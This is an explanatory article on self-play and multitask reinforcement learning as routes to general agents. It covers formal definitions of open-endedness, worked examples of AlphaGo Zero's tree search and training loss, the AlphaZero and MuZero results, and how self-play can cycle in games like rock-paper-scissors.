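# Self-Play and Multitask Reinforcement Learning as Routes to General AI Agents

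## What are self-play and multitask reinforcement learning, and why expect general agents from them?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher next time. Self-play and multitask reinforcement learning are two ways of giving such a program things to practise on. In self-play, the program or copies of it supply the opponents, partners or problems. In multitask reinforcement learning, one program practises on many different tasks at once. Some researchers expect this kind of training to produce general agents, meaning programs that can take on a very wide range of tasks, and eventually agents that do better than people.

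### Learning from reward

In a simple example of reinforcement learning, a program called the agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares and can step left or right. The exit is the rightmost square. Everything outside the agent is the environment, which here consists of the squares, a wall at the left end (stepping into it leaves the agent where it was) and the rule that assigns reward. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 10 for reaching the exit. Its policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed. One complete attempt, from start to exit, is a rollout. A policy that always steps right reaches the exit in two steps and scores 10 − 2 = 8 points. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability takes 14 steps on average, so its expected score is 10 − 14 = −4.

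The agent has to discover that right is the correct direction. A typical training algorithm starts from something like the coin-tossing policy, runs many rollouts and compares their total rewards. Rollouts that head straight for the exit score 8 and wandering ones score much less, so the algorithm makes the actions in the high-scoring rollouts slightly more probable and runs another batch. After enough batches, the policy steps right almost every time. In most of the systems relevant here, the policy is a large neural network and each update changes its internal numbers, but the training loop is the same.

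Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the objective as the expected sum of rewards:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here π is the policy, s_t the situation at step t, a_t the action the policy picks there, and R the reward. E is the average over everything random in the policy and the environment. Researchers often multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number no greater than 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The formula measures only how much reward the agent gets, not how it gets it, so any behaviour that earns more counts as better, including behaviour the designer never thought of.

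When the policy is a language model, an action is a stretch of text or a command to a computer. The reward often comes from a verifier, the part of the environment that checks whether an attempt succeeded, such as a proof checker or a set of unit tests for code.

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining instead, in which a developer trains the network to predict each next word in an enormous body of mostly human text. The right answer at every position is the word the writer actually used, and the network never has to act or deal with the consequences. Applied to the corridor, pretraining would mean studying records of people walking down corridors. If everyone in the records took a detour, the network would learn the detour. Reinforcement learning can find the shorter way if some rollout happens to take it, but on hard tasks that can require a great many rollouts. Developers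 of current language models therefore pretrain first and apply reinforcement learning afterwards.

### Where the next challenge comes from

The corridor also shows two ways reinforcement learning can stall. Once the policy always steps right, every rollout scores 8, the algorithm has no differences to compare, and learning stops. If the corridor were a million squares long, the coin-tossing policy would never reach the exit in any rollout of practical length, so there would again be nothing to reinforce. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) makes the general point that an agent learns nothing more from a fixed challenge it can already solve, and is unlikely to learn much from one far beyond its ability. Continued learning therefore requires a source of new challenges between these extremes.

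*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself, and fits most of the known algorithms into one loop. The trainer keeps a population of policies, draws opponents from it, trains a new policy against them and adds the result to the population. The trainer then measures how the policies perform and uses the results to decide which opponents to draw next. Self-play is attractive because it supplies an opponent that is always roughly as good as the learner and improves when the learner does, so nobody has to design a stronger one. It is simplest in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go.

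People also use "self-play" more loosely than that. *Beyond Games* (2023), a survey of AlphaZero-style search outside games, found no accepted definition and many claims of self-play in single-player problems, where it was unclear what the agent was playing against. The survey reserves the term for multi-player settings and uses "self-competition" for schemes that score an agent against its own earlier version. Work on language models has extended "self-play" to cover a model that sets problems for itself. A proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them, and the two may be the same network. The rules of chess give every finished game a result, but no rule ensures that a problem made up by a model has an answer or is worth solving.

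Multitask reinforcement learning relies on breadth instead. The trainer assembles a large set of tasks and trains one policy to maximise its reward across all of them, usually with the aim of transfer, or improvement on tasks outside the training set. An agent trained on ten thousand different mazes has at least some reason to learn how to search, whereas always going right may be enough in a single corridor. AdA, another DeepMind agent, practised in a simulated 3D world with about 25 billion possible task variants, but people still set the limits on what those tasks could include. Jiang and colleagues call a simulator "static" if its factors of variation stay the same throughout training, and they point out that such a simulator provides experience only of the domain its designers built, however many settings it has.

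An automatic curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that adjusts to what the agent can currently learn. For example, the corridor could grow by one square whenever the agent mastered the current length. One common method, used to train AdA, estimates how much the agent could learn from each task and picks promising tasks more often. POET, a system from 2019, also creates new tasks. It pairs each agent in a population with its own terrain, makes small random changes to the terrains, and occasionally moves an agent from one terrain to another. Some of its agents solved terrains that agents trained directly on them could not.

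These labels overlap considerably. Self-play produces a curriculum as a by-product because the opponents improve along with the learner, and a trainer can also apply a curriculum to a fixed set of tasks or to tasks generated by a proposer. It is more useful to ask what generates a system's next challenge and what would make that source run out.

### The hope behind these methods

An agent that learns by imitation is limited by its data, but a process that generates its own challenges may have no such limit. Jiang and colleagues point out that any finite dataset, however large, is incomplete and becomes outdated as the world changes. An agent that keeps finding new problems at the edge of its ability could in principle overcome both limitations, since each new skill can bring further problems within reach. They argue that if such an agent also retains its past solutions and continues indefinitely,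 it should eventually develop a wider range of abilities than any less effective explorer can.

Generality has a fairly modest meaning here. Model A is more general than model B, relative to a set of tasks, if A reaches a pass mark on more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on those B already passes. This makes the claim testable, at least when someone has written down the task set.

The argument is hard to fault, but it depends almost entirely on its two conditions. Neural networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones, and whether the process can continue indefinitely is disputed. Jiang and colleagues do not think reinforcement learning meets the conditions by itself, because an agent in a static simulator is limited to that simulator, much as an imitator is limited to its dataset. They propose an outer loop that keeps searching for new data or environments, and an inner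 loop that trains on what the outer loop finds. Self-play, problem-setting and automatic curricula could each serve as the outer loop. Whether any of them keeps going is an empirical question, and testing it first requires a definition of "keeps going".

### A definition of open-endedness

The most explicit attempt to define open-endedness comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind. Under their definition, a system is open-ended from an observer's perspective if and only if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. An artifact can be anything the system produces in sequence, such as aircraft designs, research papers, or the successive policies in a training run.

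Formally, an observer watches a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After seeing the first t, it has a statistical model that predicts later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly the observer predicts artifact T after seeing only the first t.

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

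A sequence of artifacts is novel if, for an observer whose knowledge is fixed at some moment, every later artifact is eventually followed by a more surprising one. The sequence is learnable if seeing more of its history makes any given later artifact less surprising. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who knows only Newtonian mechanics. The student would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier work makes the later work easier to anticipate.

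Whether a system is open-ended depends heavily on the observer. If a system designs aircraft, a mouse might find the designs new but could learn nothing from them, while an alien with a vast knowledge of aerospace might understand every design and find none of them new. The same system could be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering.

Random noise does not meet the definition, which is a point in the definition's favour because a naive measure of novelty would rank noise very highly. Suppose a television shows uniform static. The observer soon learns the distribution, and from then on the expected loss is the same for every future frame, so no frame is more surprising than the ones before it. If somebody keeps switching to new channels, each with its own arbitrary distribution, the observer keeps being surprised, but learnability fails because past channels carry no information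 about the next one.

A fixed dataset also fails to be open-ended, though less clearly, because its surprises eventually run out for an observer who can model all of it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the foundation models of their day (large models with broad pretraining, such as language models) were not open-ended for any observer able to model the training data. Humans can't model that much data, so someone reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order would keep finding novel and learnable articles until their memory gave out. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that developers retrain their models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions, and that a model's output depends on what a user gives it. Their conclusion therefore applies to a single round of pretraining on a fixed corpus, and leaves open whether a language model that goes on to learn by reinforcement is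 open-ended.

Their leading positive case is AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor at Go. The artifacts are the successive policies it produced during training. Strong human players found its moves improbable and lost to it. They could improve by studying its play, but further training produced policies that beat even people who had studied the earlier ones. The policies were therefore both novel and learnable to an expert. An average player would eventually stop learning from the games. An oracle that already knew perfect play, and judged each policy by how it fared against that play, would find nothing novel.

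Read strictly, the novelty condition requires endless surprises, but Go is a finite game, so a program's improvement at it must eventually stop. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon. They put AdA's horizon at roughly one month of training, after which new abilities began to level off because its task space was limited in richness and its network in size. People have observed only this weaker property, which falls well short of what the hope for general agents requires.

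### What the definition leaves out

Neither inequality includes a term for reward, skill or benefit to anyone. Hughes and colleagues define "interesting" through the observer's loss function, so the interesting features of an artifact are the ones the observer chooses to predict. They acknowledge that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics, an open-ended system might end up pursuing obscure theorems. The inequalities also don't measure coverage, so a system can keep producing novel and learnable policies and still have weaknesses in its play that an amateur could exploit. Other researchers found such weaknesses in reimplementations of AlphaZero.

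Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, raise the related objection that an agent can generate novel and learnable policies forever without getting better at anything. They base their own definition on reward. Their setting is the bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one action from a set and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts about the environment. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level is the least information about those facts that an agent needs to earn that much on average. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time.

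Having many arms is not enough to meet this standard. With 1,000 arms, it takes at most about 10 bits to name the best one, so the useful information soon runs out. Infinitely many arms also fail if their average rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, because the average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time. The example that passes works like a machine with infinitely many switches, and the agent can turn on any finite number of them together. Each switch adds an unknown amount to the reward, −1 on average, so most switches do harm and the agent has to discover the good ones. The gains from the good switches it finds add up. Zhu and Van Roy prove nothing about language agents, which are very different from bandits, but their result suggests that an endless supply of tasks may not help much in multitask training unless what the agent learns from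 one task keeps helping in later ones.

The definition also doesn't include safety. Hughes and colleagues discuss it separately, and treat human understanding and human direction as minimum requirements for any open-ended system worth building. The definition does have one link to oversight, which is that a system stops being open-ended for people when they can no longer learn from what it produces. But the system can keep running even when it no longer meets the definition.

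Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the same definition and explain the danger it implies. Novelty means that an observer at any moment will always face less predictable artifacts later, so a safety check on today's output is weak evidence about later output. They also note that novelty and learnability don't guarantee alignment with human values, which must be measured separately. The warning about one-off checks seems to me a correct reading of the mathematics, but it applies to an observer who stops watching. Learnability implies that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting each coming artifact. Sheth and colleagues also say that open-ended systems optimise no fixed objective, which would leave the usual alignment methods with nothing to work on. This is true of some open-ended systems but not of AlphaGo,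 which satisfies their definition and whose objective was always to win at Go.

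## How did self-play take game programs past the best human players?

Programs that improve by playing themselves are much older than AlphaGo. In the 1950s and 1960s Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote a checkers program that adjusted how it scored positions as it played. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), which introduced AlphaGo Zero, traces temporal-difference learning back to Samuel's program. In this method, a program estimates how good its position is, plays on, estimates again, and moves the earlier estimate towards the later one, which reflects more of the game.

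Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, applied the method to backgammon in the early 1990s. His program, TD-Gammon, used a neural network to estimate each side's chances. It began with random weights and played both sides of every game. Tech Monitor reported that it ran on an IBM workstation and played well enough to beat experts. By 1993 it had played about 1.5 million games against itself and was slightly weaker than the best human players. Experts later adopted some of its unusual opening moves.

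Go was harder, and two earlier programs that learned it by self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo, which DeepMind published in 2016, also started with some human knowledge. Its developers first trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then refined it by reinforcement learning. They trained a second network, the value network, to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, a search used the policy network to select promising moves, then evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and with quick simulated games played to the end.

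Silver, Huang and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 a stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. AlphaGo had begun by imitating human players, but a year later AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games.

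### The network and the search

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the board position together with its recent history, and θ is the network's adjustable weights. The policy output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value output v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move, with −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. The weights start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

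Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. For every move a from every position s in the tree, it stores the network's probability P(s, a), known as the prior, a visit count N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions that the search has reached through that move. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves down the tree, always taking the one with the largest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), until the path reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated.
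2. Run the network once on that position to get priors for its moves and a value v.
3. Go back up the path, add 1 to each visit count and include v in each average. The sign of v flips at alternate levels, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The second term in the selection rule is

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q favours moves that have worked out well so far. U is an exploration bonus. It starts high for a move with a high prior, shrinks each time the search visits that move, and slowly grows while the search visits other moves. The constant c sets the balance between Q and U.

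AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then converted the visit counts at the current position into a new set of move probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

When τ is 1, the probability of a move is its share of the visits. As τ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the most visited move. In training games, the program used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves to get a variety of positions, and a value close to 0 after that.

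### One position, worked through

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them priors of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Let c be 1. For simplicity, assume that every simulation through A returns a value of −0.2 and every simulation through B returns +0.4, although these values vary in a real search. The table gives Q + U for each move at some of the first ten simulations.

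| Simulation | A | B | C | Move followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (a tie, which the highest prior breaks) |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.24 | A |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.26 | B |

The other five simulations also follow B. After ten simulations A has 2 visits, B has 8 and C has none, so with τ = 1 the search turns the network's (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.2, 0.8, 0). C might be a very strong move that ten simulations missed, but its bonus keeps growing, and if the search continued, simulation 24 would be the first to try it. During training AlphaGo Zero also mixed random noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of one quarter, so that no move was permanently ruled out.

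The program now picks a move according to π, searches again from the next position, and carries on until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Each position in the game becomes a training example consisting of s, π and z, and training changes the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, and the second penalises policy outputs that differ from the search's distribution. The third keeps the weights small so that the network doesn't memorise its data.

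In the example, suppose v was 0.1 and the player to move went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is −(0.2 log 0.6 + 0.8 log 0.3) ≈ 1.07, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.50 if p matched π. If a single training step of size 0.1 acted directly on v and on the raw scores behind the probabilities, it would move the policy from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to about (0.58, 0.32, 0.10), and v from 0.10 to 0.28. An actual step changes weights that all positions share, so a correction in one position also affects the outputs in similar ones.

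The updated network then guides the searches in the next batch of games, and those searches supply the next targets. In AlphaGo Zero, each batch was 25,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far. It replaced that network for self-play only if it won more than 55% of the 400 games.

### How the search improves on the network that guides it

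The network can improve by training on the output of a search that relies on the same network because the search also uses the rules of the game, which add information from outside the network. The rules determine exactly which position follows each move, so the search can apply the network to positions several moves ahead, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. Suppose move A looks natural but lets the opponent capture a large group of stones two moves later. Even a mediocre network may rate the position after the capture as bad. The search would then shift its visits away from A, and training would lower A's prior. The network's first guess would then reflect what the earlier search found, so the next search could use its simulations to look further along other moves.

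The network's estimates further down the tree could be wrong too, and the search could then reinforce a mistake. The game result z provides a check because it comes from the rules, not the network. Early in training, the value output can be reliable only for positions near the end of a game, where the result is nearly settled. Searches that reach those positions improve play slightly earlier in the game, and accurate values gradually spread back to earlier positions.

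Monte Carlo tree search may also work well with neural networks because it averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out. The alpha-beta search of traditional chess programs instead passes the best line's evaluation straight up to the current position, and can pass the largest error up with it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) offer this explanation in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, but they did not test it separately.

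The final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when the network played its most probable move without searching. On this scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The rating without search was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. Even after 40 days of training, the network had learned only part of what search could add, so it could still learn from each search.

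None of these targets came from human play. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured variations that had been unknown. The program mastered ladders, which are long chains of forced captures, only late in training, although they are among the first things a human beginner learns.

### Starting from human games and starting from nothing

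The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. Its rating passed AlphaGo Lee's after 36 hours. After the full three days, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, with two hours of thinking time per player, as in the match against Lee Sedol. It used one machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs across many machines. A second version, with a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero faced only other programs in these tests, so the case that it was superhuman depends on those programs' wins over humans, but the inference seems safe given such large margins.

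To test the value of human games more directly, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves from a large database, and gave it the same kind of search. This player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network still predicted professionals' moves better, matching them in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. The self-taught network therefore won partly by playing differently from people.

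Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who wrote a commentary on the work, concluded that programs based on reinforcement learning can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise, as Axios reported in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). The experiment supports this conclusion for programs that only imitate people. It does not show that human games are a bad starting point for reinforcement learning. The closest comparison is the match with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. But Master also kept the hand-designed inputs and quick simulated games of earlier versions, so its defeat can't be attributed to the human games alone.

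Network design also complicates the 100–0 result. When the researchers tested designs on a fixed set of games, replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a more modern one added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. Neither change depended on whether the program learned from people.

In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the program's strength to no longer being constrained by the limits of human knowledge. That is fair for strategy, but people still supplied the rules, a network design that matched the grid of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value.

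### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero stopped using Go's symmetries, which chess and shogi (Japanese chess) don't have. It also predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning, which allowed for draws, and it generated games with the latest network without first testing it against the previous best. The rest of the algorithm barely changed. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same network design and nearly the same settings for all three games (*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, 2018). They tested AlphaZero against the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days in Go.

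| Game | Training time | Time to pass a strong earlier program | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | 91.2% wins against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 61% wins against AlphaGo Zero |

The training times are short only because DeepMind used so much hardware. It generated the games on 5,000 TPUs and trained the networks on another 16. The nine hours of chess training would have taken a single TPU about five years, and the 13 days of Go training nearly 180 years.

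AlphaZero beat Stockfish decisively at chess, but by a narrower margin than the count of wins and losses suggests, because most games were drawn. With each draw counted as half a point, it scored 57%. The earlier preprint had reported a match of only 100 games, at one minute per move. The 2018 match gave each side three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero also won further matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of opening moves. Each program ran on hardware that suited it, so the two did not use equal amounts of computing. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its network evidently directed the search to far better candidate moves.

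AlphaZero is general only in a limited sense. DeepMind used the same training method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Under the earlier definition, in which a more general model passes more of a set of tasks, the three trained programs are no more general than any other specialist program.

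### What MuZero removed, and what it kept

AlphaZero used the rules in three places inside its search: to work out the position after each simulated move, to list the legal moves there, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaces all three with a model that it learns. The model has three parts:

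- s₀ = h(o₁, …, o_t) converts the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers.
- (r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k−1}, a_k) predicts the reward and the next hidden state after an imagined action.
- (p_k, v_k) = f(s_k) gives a policy and a value, as in AlphaZero.

To train the model, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and runs the model forward five steps, using the moves actually played. It then adjusts all three parts to bring the predicted policies, values and rewards closer to the recorded search distributions, results and rewards. The model therefore has to represent only what helps with these predictions, so its hidden state need not correspond to a picture of the board.

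MuZero kept the tree search, with a nearly identical selection formula, and still used the visit counts as training targets. Its training games followed the true rules, which determined each new position and the final result, and it could look up the legal moves in the current position. "Without the rules" therefore describes only how MuZero plans, since it still needed something to enforce the rules in order to learn.

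For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 to train MuZero. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but in Go its learned model still performed as well as the true rules in searches of 10 seconds per move.

Schrittwieser and colleagues then applied MuZero to 57 Atari video games, again training a separate network for each. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 2,041%, and it beat the best previous program on 42 games. Search during play helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. MuZero played well even with one simulation, which suggests that its policy had already learned most of what search could add.

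### The conditions these successes shared

Tesauro described several of the relevant conditions in 1995 in *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon*. He wrote that board games can be extremely complex to play well, but they have clear measures of performance, and a computer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the outcome.

The search needs a way to predict what would happen after moves that nobody has played. AlphaZero had an exact simulator, and MuZero learned an adequate one from games with exact rules, so both worked with very regular dynamics. MuZero's model predicts a single next state for each action, and its designers left chance events to future work. They also note that the method does not directly address games such as poker, where players can't see each other's cards.

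The result of each game also has to be unambiguous. Human scoring rules for Go are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, which often happens when a beginner program plays itself. Silver and colleagues trained their program with rules that can score any final position, then returned to the usual Chinese rules for matches. They also ended any game that reached 722 moves. With these changes, every one of the millions of training games gave a correct training signal without a human judge.

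The programs could also play extremely quickly. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for sixty years would finish about 219,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played more than twenty times that in three days. MuZero used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play, and played them in 12 hours. Mistakes did no harm, so the programs could begin with random moves. Whether AlphaGo Zero's speed has any bearing on learning outside games is disputed.

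Finally, the board games have two players with opposed interests, so self-play could always supply a well-matched opponent. Even a game of Go between two beginners has a winner, so the program could learn from the start. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly throughout training, although ratings from games between versions of the same program can hide weaknesses that a different opponent would find.

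The Atari games show what can happen without such an opponent. All 57 had a simulator and a clear score and could be played many times quickly, and MuZero did very well in most of them. But in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must carry out a long series of actions before scoring anything, it averaged 0 points, while a human tester averaged 4,753. It also scored 0 in *Pitfall!*, where the human score was 6,464. These games are much like the corridor of a million squares, because random play almost never reaches a reward and the difficulty does not adjust to the learner.

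## When does self-play stall, go in circles or leave blind spots?

AlphaGo Zero's rating came mostly from games against its own earlier versions, but beating earlier versions is not always progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a program could keep beating its predecessor by switching from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, without ever getting better. Game theory has a measure of strength that doesn't depend on which opponents a program has played.

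### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, let u(π, σ) be the average payoff to a player with policy π against an opponent with policy σ. The opponent's average payoff is −u(π, σ). A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could increase their average payoff by changing only their own policy.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its user at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. If both sides have the same options, the value is 0, so a player at equilibrium can't lose on average to anyone. (Go and chess count as symmetric in this sense if the players meet twice and swap colours.) The exploitability of a policy is how far it falls short of this guarantee against the opponent best suited to beat it:

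exploitability(π) = value of the game − min over σ of u(π, σ)

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points. No reply does better, so the exploitability is 0.25. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

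Nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers can instead train an opponent specifically to beat the policy. The amount that opponent wins is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Suppose a trainer starts with a policy that always plays rock, and trains each new policy to beat the previous one. The second policy always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the fourth always plays rock again. Each new policy wins every game against its predecessor, but exploitability stays at 1.

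Fictitious play keeps all past policies and trains the next one against their average. The table shows a run of fictitious play from the same starting point. When two moves are equally good replies, the trainer picks the one it did not pick last time.

| Policies so far | Rock, paper, scissors | Best reply to the average | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
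| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | Paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | Scissors | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | Rock | 1/6 |
| 9 | 4, 2, 3 | Paper | 1/9 |
| 12 | 4, 5, 3 | Scissors | 1/12 |

After three policies, for example, the average opponent plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. Scissors wins two thirds of games against it and loses a third, so its average payoff is 1/3. With this tie rule, the exploitability after n policies is exactly 1/n, and the average opponent approaches playing each move a third of the time. Fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, though often more slowly than this.

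The guarantee covers only the average. Each new policy in the table still plays a single move every time, so the latest policy always has an exploitability of 1. To benefit from the guarantee, a player would have to pick one of the past policies at random before each game.

Real training changes a policy in small steps, but small steps can go in circles too. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the disc game. A policy is a point (v₁, v₂) in a disc, and its payoff against (w₁, w₂) is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The equilibrium is the centre, and exploitability is proportional to the distance from it. Suppose the current policy is (1, 0). The direction that most improves its payoff against itself is (0, −1), so a step of size 0.1 leads to (1, −0.1). The new policy beats the old one by 0.1, but it has moved sideways and very slightly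 away from the centre. Every later step does the same, so the policy circles the equilibrium without approaching it. According to *A-PSRO* (2023), gradient-based training often stagnates in cycles like this because most real games are partly cyclic.

### Splitting a game into transitive and cyclic parts

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, each policy v has a rating f(v), and its payoff against policy w is f(v) − f(w). In a purely cyclic game, every policy's average payoff over all opponents is 0, so a policy that beats some opponents must lose to others.

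Suppose policy A beats B by an average of 0.7 points, B beats C by 0.7, and C beats A by 0.1. If each policy's rating is its average payoff against all three (with 0 against itself), A has a rating of 0.2, B has 0 and C has −0.2. The ratings predict that A will beat C by 0.4, but it loses by 0.1. This difference of 0.5 is the cyclic part of the payoffs, which also adds 0.5 to A's margin over B and to B's margin over C. A league table based on these ratings would put A first without showing that it loses to C, the bottom policy.

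Self-play relies on the transitive part of a game, where a policy that beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones. When this holds, self-play works very well, and better than training against a fixed opponent, which the learner soon outgrows.

Where the assumption fails, the usual remedy is to train against a population of policies. In one common method, the trainer plays all the existing policies against each other and records the payoffs in a table. It then computes the table's Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of the existing policies, and trains a new policy against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the first new policy is paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play paper, so the next policy is scissors. The equilibrium of all three is to play each a third of the time, which no policy can beat, so the search ends after two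 additions instead of cycling forever.

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a variant in which each policy in the mixture trains only against the ones that it beats or ties with. Training against policies that beat it would reduce the population's variety. For example, training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors. They compared the methods on Colonel Blotto, where two players each divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area. With equal amounts of training, their variant did best and the final self-play agent did worst. But when they treated all the agents that self-play had produced as a population, self-play slightly outperformed the other two population methods. Much of the benefit in Blotto may come simply from keeping old agents. Variety matters too, since *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) warns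 that a population without enough of it gets trapped in local cycles that are easy to exploit.

### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest that plain self-play succeeded at Go because cycles are not equally common at every level of skill. They picture a game's policies as a spinning top, where height is skill and the width at each height is the amount of cycling among policies of that skill. The top is narrow at the bottom, where policies lose to nearly everything, very wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

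The middle can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. In their construction, each player first places stones only on their own half of the board, in an order that encodes a 1,000-bit identity number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table, and the player listed as the loser loses on purpose, for example by resigning. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle of that size. No person would play like this, but an algorithm that searches blindly among policies could get stuck among these.

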